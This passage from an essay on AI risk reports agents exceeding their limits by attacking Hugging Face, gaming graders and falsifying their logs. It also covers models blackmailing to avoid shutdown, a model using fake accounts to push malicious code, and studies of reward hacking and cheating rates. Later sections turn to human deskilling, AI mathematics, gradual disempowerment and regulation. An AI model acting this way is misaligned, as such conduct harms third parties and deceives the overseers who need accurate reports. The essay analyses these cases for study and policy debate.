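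*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the test. Sonnet 4.5 then did well on the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Opus 4.5's good behaviour is therefore more encouraging than Sonnet 4.5's good test result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

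In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days.

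The trouble started mostly with agents that had been given impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had included by mistake. These agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They already had a shortcut to the answers, but expected the program to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents attacked the company to get around this check, which, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on.

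Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned work. Many also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications.

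The most direct harm was the intrusion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 and that OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. The investigators also mention a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was outside the scope of their work. Their account is limited because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, and because the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

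In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026), a sceptic, gives two possible explanations for the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. Either the companies' security and testing were slapdash, or their models are close to slipping out of control. Sam says the companies broadly accept the second explanation, and adds that a cynic could regard their admissions as publicity stunts.

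Considerable evidence supports the first reading. The tasks were broken, the isolation failed, and OpenAI had assigned the agents to work on hacking. One of the models was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

Anthropic, Amodei's company, drew a different lesson from its own incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This fits Amodei's wider view that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and inspect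 their models, which is one reason he wants the industry to slow down.

Poor security explains how OpenAI's agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked a company. An ordinary program given an impossible task would have stopped or returned an error. Sceptics have a better case in Anthropic's four incidents, because a model misinformed about where it is may do damage without intending to harm real people.

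A British test is harder to blame on a setup mistake, because the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But the test left out the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general releases, so the public versions might have refused.

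Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, and found no case as serious as its original four, though it did not include the British test in that study. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, from various sources, in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. The list shows that the behaviour happens outside blackmail scenarios, but it can't show how often, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well.

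One of the Hugging Face investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The attack may have involved imitation of other agents' behaviour rather than of fiction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Of the agents who had seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no earlier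 work. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

If agents learn from one another this readily, a single bad example could matter a lot in a company that runs thousands of them. But the 33% that cheated first had no other agent to copy, so imitation cannot fully explain the cheating.

### Whether stories taught models to misbehave

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents worked through tedious technical problems to get a passing score, which is not a familiar plot. The blackmail scenario is much closer to fiction, since a machine that learns it will be shut down and blackmails the person responsible could come from a film.

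Anthropic now thinks the resemblance matters. Euronews (2026) quotes the company's belief that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, either through its safety examples or through its training for other skills. They came to favour a third explanation, that the safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test required the model to act by itself through software tools. On this account, Claude lacked relevant training, so it treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned from the internet that an AI behaves in one.

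They found some support for this in a related test, in which a model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, perhaps because the new name made it act less like the character Anthropic had trained. It still misbehaved often under its own name.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on new fiction in which AI systems acted admirably. This made harmful behaviour less common, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of documents, which combined such stories with material about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

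This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence that stories corrupted it, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Methods that didn't use fiction worked at least as well. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of an AI resisting temptation, harmful behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the temptation was wrong, it fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing a moral dilemma achieved a similar improvement with far less text. In October 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause of the blackmail.

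In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text about AI more directly. They trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), far fewer than leading models have. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most material about AI removed, including news, research and science fiction. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, such as whether to make its successor loyal to itself or to its developers.

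| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI from the training data made the model choose better, so the ordinary mixture was probably doing some harm. The evidence that extra bad examples do further harm is weak. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the rise in bad choices from 45% to 51% may only mean that the model's choices became more random, and the rate did not rise in the other scenarios. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect.

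Companies train models further before releasing them, and Tice and colleagues did the same with simpler methods than the leading companies use. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose initial training included good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model whose initial training included extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because further training could more easily correct behaviour the model had already learned to represent. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm remained after the further training.

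The filter removed warnings from safety researchers along with novels, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the harm. People who write about dangerous AI for good reasons may be adding to the problem. Having them stop would be a poor solution, since people need to discuss the risks, and adding good examples worked much better than removing text.

Stories that show bad behaviour might also end up in training data, because a company's filter for harmful instructions could miss them.

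### Why a fictional origin would not make the behaviour harmless

The simplest reading of the blackmail tests, which The Next Web (2026) describes, is that Claude had learned a pattern from stories, the test matched it, and Claude produced the words that usually come next. This explanation does not require Claude to have goals of its own.

That may be an accurate account of what happened inside the model, but the executive would receive the same threatening email either way. A chatbot that continues a story only produces more text, but an agent with access to email, money or a company's servers turns its predictions into actions. If the agent predicts that a machine under threat would copy itself elsewhere, and it has the means, it may copy itself.

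Situations that resemble fiction also occur in real life. For example, AI companies regularly replace old models with new ones, and their staff discuss it in writing. A system that had learned to act like a machine in a thriller might behave perfectly for months, then misbehave when it encountered such a situation. It might also conceal its plans until it was strong enough to carry them out, as machines in fiction often do.

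The origin of the misbehaviour matters more for predicting how future systems will behave. Instrumental convergence implies that a more intelligent system with a bad goal will be better at recognising that it should avoid being switched off. If the system is instead imitating stories, greater intelligence should help it distinguish a real office from a film, and so make it less likely to act out the story at work. If imitation is the main cause, developers can also address the problem easily by training on better examples, and people who fear superintelligence have somewhat less reason to worry about this particular behaviour.

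The debunking argument does not necessarily succeed, because it assumes that the stories are independent of any real danger. That assumption is false if training on the stories makes AI behave like the machines in them. Someone who fears AI because of a film might then have a poor reason for a belief that is true partly because of the film.

### Whether more capable models behave worse

AISI looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where each task has rules about what a model may do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined cheated at least some of the time, but that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than others. AISI concludes that training methods have a large influence on cheating. It uses "cheating" without assuming an intention to deceive, and some models described their actions as allowed. Asking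 models about their actions was not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking tasks. Telling the models which methods were forbidden and that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more with these instructions. Misunderstanding the rules can therefore explain much of the cheating in such tests, but not all of it.

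The security company Gray Swan measures cheating in more ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. In one, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Faisal gives these results from December 2026:

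| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences at the top are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top three and the bottom two, however, is far too large to be chance. Two of the most capable models available, Astra and Fable 5.2, are among those that cheated least, and the cheating rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold. This is strong evidence that greater capability does not automatically bring more misbehaviour, and it supports the view that careful engineering can make AI safer.

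Misbehaviour in small tasks matters even at low rates because it may carry over to large ones. Cawley (2026) makes this argument in the title of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The argument has some experimental support. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

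Total harm can rise even as models misbehave less often, because one successful attack on a power grid would do more harm than a great many deleted files. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. If a future model cheated as rarely as Astra but did 100 times as much damage each time as Flash, it would cause more harm than Flash over the same amount of work.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, though only as a best guess. Their main reason was that the models lacked the necessary capabilities, and they put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards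 and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The low rating is evidence against the fear that the models of summer 2026 were about to take over. It does not show that alignment is solved, because limited capability is a safeguard that every AI company is working to remove. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal report.

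AI systems could behave well now and still become dangerous later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) thought that most current language models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour with scale among the limits of its assessment.

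### Evidence that should change people's minds

People who blame AI misbehaviour on the tests should reconsider if an agent does serious harm in ordinary work, on a task it could have completed honestly and with its normal safeguards on. The Hugging Face attack comes close, but sceptics can still reasonably blame the tests because it involved impossible tasks and a hacking benchmark. That explanation would be much harder to defend if an agent asked to prepare a company's accounts carried out a similar attack.

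The most useful experiment for those who blame fiction would be to train a large model on text with almost nothing about AI, then give it both the blackmail scenario and an impossible task. Tice and colleagues could not run this test because their models were too small to act as agents. The evidence so far suggests that blackmail would become much rarer but cheating would not, because developers reward agents for passing tests regardless of what the agents have read. If both disappeared, the case for blaming stories would be far stronger.

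People who expect superintelligence to turn on humanity should worry less if cheating stays rare as models grow much more capable, but only if the models cannot tell a test from real work. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI investigated its misconduct, but the two organisations disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models noticed they were being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats such awareness as part of the question of whether test results hold in real use, and describes how OpenAI supplements its tests by monitoring models during training and deployment.

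A change in METR's reasons would be more informative than another verdict of low risk. If reviewers with full access concluded that a model could cause a catastrophe but that its training made this very unlikely, optimists would have the evidence they now lack. If the reviewers instead found a model with both the ability and the inclination to cause one, whether the inclination came from fiction would no longer matter much.

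## What people keep and lose once machines do better

Even if developers solved these problems and AI systems reliably did what people intended, people could still lose something once machines did their work better. Machines already outperform people in several fields, so there is some evidence about what happens next.

### Chess and Go

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which players could consult computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament of this kind, ahead of teams that included grandmasters.

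Prescott's 2015 article *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind* argued that a malevolent AI would have to outwit people and their own loyal AI together, "a combination that will best either on their own". Its example was chess, where the best players at the time were teams of people and computers.

The advantage did not last, because a human partner helps only while their judgement is sometimes better than the machine's. Programs improved until a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and the rules allow programs, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws.

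People still play chess, even though computers now play it better than any person. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, although not all of them play and many joined because of the pandemic and a popular television drama. Spectators still watch Magnus Carlsen, although a phone could beat him, because they want to see what a person can do. The main loss has been trust. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in the toilet during a tournament, and a brilliant move can now make other players suspicious.

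DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, four games to one in 2016. Lee retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". Other professionals studied the new programs and got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that no professional had made in the same position before, and these were better than earlier new moves.

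The study shows that people can learn from a machine that outperforms them, even if it never gives reasons for its moves. Some players had probably memorized moves from a program at home, though, so they may not all have become more creative.

Chess and Go organizers can ban computers during games because the point is a contest between people. Most work can't be protected this way. A hospital could not ban a better diagnostic program to keep diagnosis challenging for doctors who enjoy it. Mathematics is in between, since people want its results but many also value the thinking that leads to them.

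### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula estimates that count with an error of about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and it sets a similar limit for numbers too large for anyone to check by counting.

In a note that Mowshowitz quotes, Levent Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" problem and then finding the real setting that resembled it. Claude took the lead from there. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a related problem about functions. Stepanov's argument depends on how many times a root repeats, which has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, a suggestion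 Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have √*X* links, or a thousand for a sum up to a million.

Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits from a flattering account of Claude, but the account also gives a person an important role. That role resembles the one people had in early chess teams, where they chose the direction and computers did the deep calculation. Mathematicians may not keep it for long. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

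Alpöge released no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Volunteers then had to rule out four ways in which the code could mislead them, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains:

1. The formal statement might not match the real hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
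2. The code might not run. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code might prove something else under the same name. Two independent tools compared what it proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. The proof might exploit a bug in Lean. Several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it too.

The volunteers ran these checkers on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. They certified the proof within about a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that an independent program separately checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

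People can sometimes verify work they could not have done themselves, but few questions outside mathematics and programming are exact enough for a computer to check the answer.

Verifying the proof did not lead people to understand it. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. The proof may contain both, but it is too long and rough to tell yet. A version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed five days later. Rubinstein also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proved none of them outright.

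Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had been working on a proof without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Finding errors quickly is good for mathematics, but Masullo lost the chance to fix them in private and to be first.

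### The Fields medallists' declaration

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, had objected to this race two months earlier in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They published it on September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before.

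The Fields medallists accept that AI can solve important problems, but they argue that solving problems is only a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for it, as 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) summarizes. When people solved famous problems, they had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it. A company that trains AI to solve as many problems as possible can produce answers without new ideas or the discussion that makes them learnable. Similarly, OpenAI's boat-racing program collected points without finishing the race.

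The medallists also worry about students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems. As an example, Fields medallist Tim Gowers recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote out the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and subtracted each from the next to get 7, 19, 37 and 61. Subtracting again gave 12, 18 and 24, and a third time gave 6 and 6. He found that fourth powers end in a row of 24s, fifth powers in a row of 120s, and so on. He didn't prove the theorem, but he had discovered a pattern for himself.

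A child can still do this, just as they can still learn chess. But fewer people may put in ten years of training if a machine is likely to solve any problem they choose before they do.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that understanding is the real value of mathematics but argues that mathematicians' understanding has never been complete. They routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and no one can fully absorb the thousands of pages that classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Proofs from AI would add to the tools they can rely on. Nguyen adds that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and that nobody mourns the loss of that challenge now that satellites do the work.

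The longitude comparison suits someone who needs a theorem for another purpose, since sailors wanted to know where they were and could find out with a better instrument. But many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a certificate.

In the second response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, makes a point that is more awkward for the medallists. Doğan argues that universities and journals have rewarded mathematicians for producing results for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at it. If mathematicians want to protect understanding, they could start by giving jobs and prizes to people who explain proofs. There is plenty to explain in Alpöge's 17 million lines, although AI may soon be better at explaining too.

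### Loss of skill

A worker may also lose abilities by using a machine every day. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. That is 60 fewer patients in every thousand, though the true fall could plausibly be as small as 16 or as large as 105.

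The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying. But the study compared two periods, and something else could have changed between them. In the second period the centres also performed 734 examinations with the software, so the total number of examinations rose by about three quarters, and the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Randomized trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so a change in patients or workload probably explains part of the fall.

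A randomized experiment in Turkish schools gives stronger evidence of the effect, though in students rather than experts. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version that offered hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had never had it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

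This may explain why Go professionals improved. They study with a program but then have to play without it, whereas doctors who use highlighting software can rely on it instead of looking for themselves.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Few people miss being able to work out square roots by hand. It matters more when people are supposed to supervise the machine, because a doctor who no longer notices adenomas unaided is less likely to notice when the software has missed one.

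### Young workers

If AI were replacing workers, young people would probably be affected first, since they tend to do the simpler office tasks. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

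The Canadian study also found that youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Suppose hiring fell by 15% in exposed jobs and 12% in the others. A weak economy could then explain 12 points of the fall in exposed jobs, and AI perhaps the other 3. The American and French studies suggest that the gap between exposed and other jobs is real in some places, but none of the three studies found that AI had put large numbers of people out of work.

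Even a modest fall in junior jobs could matter later, because those jobs are where people learn to do senior ones. A law firm that uses AI instead of trainees saves their salaries now, but in fifteen years it may have no experienced lawyers to check the AI. Each firm still has a reason to replace its trainees, because they could leave for a rival after the firm has paid to train them.

### Gradual disempowerment

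Losses like these could add up to a loss of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could leave humanity permanently powerless without a sudden jump in ability or a plot by machines. In the paper's account, societies serve people partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Societies also need people to function, so those that treat people too badly eventually fail. The paper argues that this need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

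| System | Why it has needed people | How AI could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers produce the goods, and their wages pay for most of them | Companies use AI workers and sell more to other automated companies |
| Culture | Ideas spread only if people pass them on, so those that destroy their followers tend to die out | AI systems write, select and pass on ideas |
| States | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who cooperate | Taxes on AI profits fund the state, and AI does the officials' work |

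Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't and may lose its customers. Workers who expect AI to do a job will not train for it, so employers will need the AI sooner. Companies that profit can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use the state to protect their place in the economy.

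People might grow richer even as their share of the economy shrank. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of the American economy. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share that people direct falls from 70% to 10%. People would then have 100 to spend, 43% more than before, but machines and the companies that run them would direct the other 900. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. If those companies bid up the price of land and energy by more than 43%, people could afford less of both than before. In the worst case, which Kulveit and colleagues call *absolute* disempowerment, people could not meet their basic needs.

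So far there are only hints of this. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output stayed around 60% for over a century. International Business Times reports that a narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of national income, is on track to fall below half in 2026 for the first time since records began in 1929. Other causes, such as weaker unions, could explain much of that decline.

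Their cultural example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm, but it has spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

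Oil-rich countries provide older evidence about states that do not need their citizens' money. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that these countries tended to be less democratic, perhaps because rulers with oil revenue need less tax and so have less reason to listen to citizens. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that growing dependence on oil made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Countries may likewise need strong institutions before AI revenue arrives.

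### Whether people could keep their influence

People could keep an income by owning the machines. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, whether or not they work. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans still get a dividend, which offers some hope, but income from ownership depends on the government to protect it.

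Voting might protect people's influence. Pensioners produce little that the economy needs, yet governments in rich democracies treat them well, partly because they vote. This is the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues, since it shows that people can have influence without being economically useful. However, pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to grow old themselves. Governments also respect elections partly because soldiers and officials might refuse to serve a government that ignored the result. A government whose police and administrators were AI systems would have less reason to fear this.

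AI that acts for individuals could help them use the power they have. A personal assistant could read a proposed law, explain how it would affect its user and find a thousand others who object. But it could not make employers need its user's labour again. It could also end up making decisions for people. If humans stop adding skill to Prescott's team of human and loyal AI, as happened with human-computer teams in chess, they will contribute only the wishes the AI serves. That may be enough if people form those wishes themselves and the AI keeps serving them.

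Thompson argues that people could restrain even a misaligned superintelligence if they could punish it. In Thompson's simplest model, the system gains more from stealing than from trading, but it trades if theft would bring a harsh enough penalty, such as a limit on its electricity. People also have to be willing to impose the penalty. If a theft does them 10 units of harm and cutting the power does them 4, the threat is credible. Once hospitals and food deliveries depend on the system, cutting the power might do them 40 units of harm, and they would probably put up with the theft. Gradual disempowerment would therefore weaken this protection even if the law still allowed people to switch the system off.

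*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is a real weakness, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote for some time and could demand a halt. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that people might not act together in time, since each step would make the next harder to resist. They also think that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome. They describe a way humanity could lose control, but the present evidence is too thin to show how likely it is.

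### What a good life could look like

Even if people kept their incomes and votes once machines surpassed them, many would have no job that needed them. Evidence from mass unemployment is discouraging. When the only factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929, researchers found that people borrowed about half as many library books, although they had far more time to read. But the villagers were also poor and anxious, and retired people with good pensions are often happy. This suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from lacking money and respect.

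In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a harder case, in which machines outperform people at everything, including activities outside work. Parents might then wonder whether a machine would raise their children better, and a drug might make exercise unnecessary. Bostrom replies, in part, that people can choose goals that only their own effort can achieve. For example, a helicopter doesn't help someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" in *The Grasshopper* (1978), and thought that people in a perfect world would spend their time playing games.

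Chess suggests that many people could still find satisfaction in activities that machines do better. That may not be enough for someone who wants to be needed, as a nurse or an inventor is. Friends and family could still need each other in some ways, because a person who wants their brother at their wedding would not accept a better guest in his place. But people could lose this too if they came to prefer AI companions that are always patient and never need help in return.

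People would also care who had chosen this life for them. A superintelligence that ran the world might let them decide things that mattered little to it, and later narrow those freedoms. They could stay healthy and comfortable, like well-kept pets, and have no way to object.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to superintelligence, proposes aiming for "viatopia" instead of any one ideal society. Viatopia is a society that may not know where it wants to end up but has the resources, wisdom and flexibility to steer towards a very good future. This suits a world in which a chess player, a nurse and a monk want different things. It would also let people correct their mistakes. If they closed their medical schools and then missed having human doctors, they could reopen one, provided someone still knew how to teach medicine.

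## How surpassing could be managed, and who should decide

People can correct their mistakes with AI only if someone can slow or stop its development before a mistake becomes permanent. In the autumn of 2026, American politicians and AI companies argued over whether the government should let companies continue developing AI quickly, require *pacing* (slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up), or prohibit superintelligence.

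| Course | What it requires | How people would check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing at speed | Companies that police themselves, and courts and police that act after harm | Watching for incidents | Nobody can undo the harm |
| Pacing | Limits on speed that rivals also keep | Inspectors inside the companies | The inspectors have no power, or a rival outside the agreement catches up |
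| Prohibition | A legal definition of superintelligence and, in time, a treaty | Licences, and controls on computer chips | Someone builds it in secret, or the law draws the line in the wrong place |

### Continuing at speed

President Donald Trump sees AI as a race. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

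Trump would rather punish misuse than inspect models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump said outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who used them for harm. Prosecution can deter a criminal who uses AI to rob a bank, but not a system that attacks without being told to, as in the Hugging Face incident. If models are too complex for an inspector to understand, their developers may not understand them either.

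Two better arguments for speed are that sick people get cures sooner and that early rules can address the wrong problem. A law written in 2023 would probably have covered chatbots but not the agents that now cause most of the trouble.

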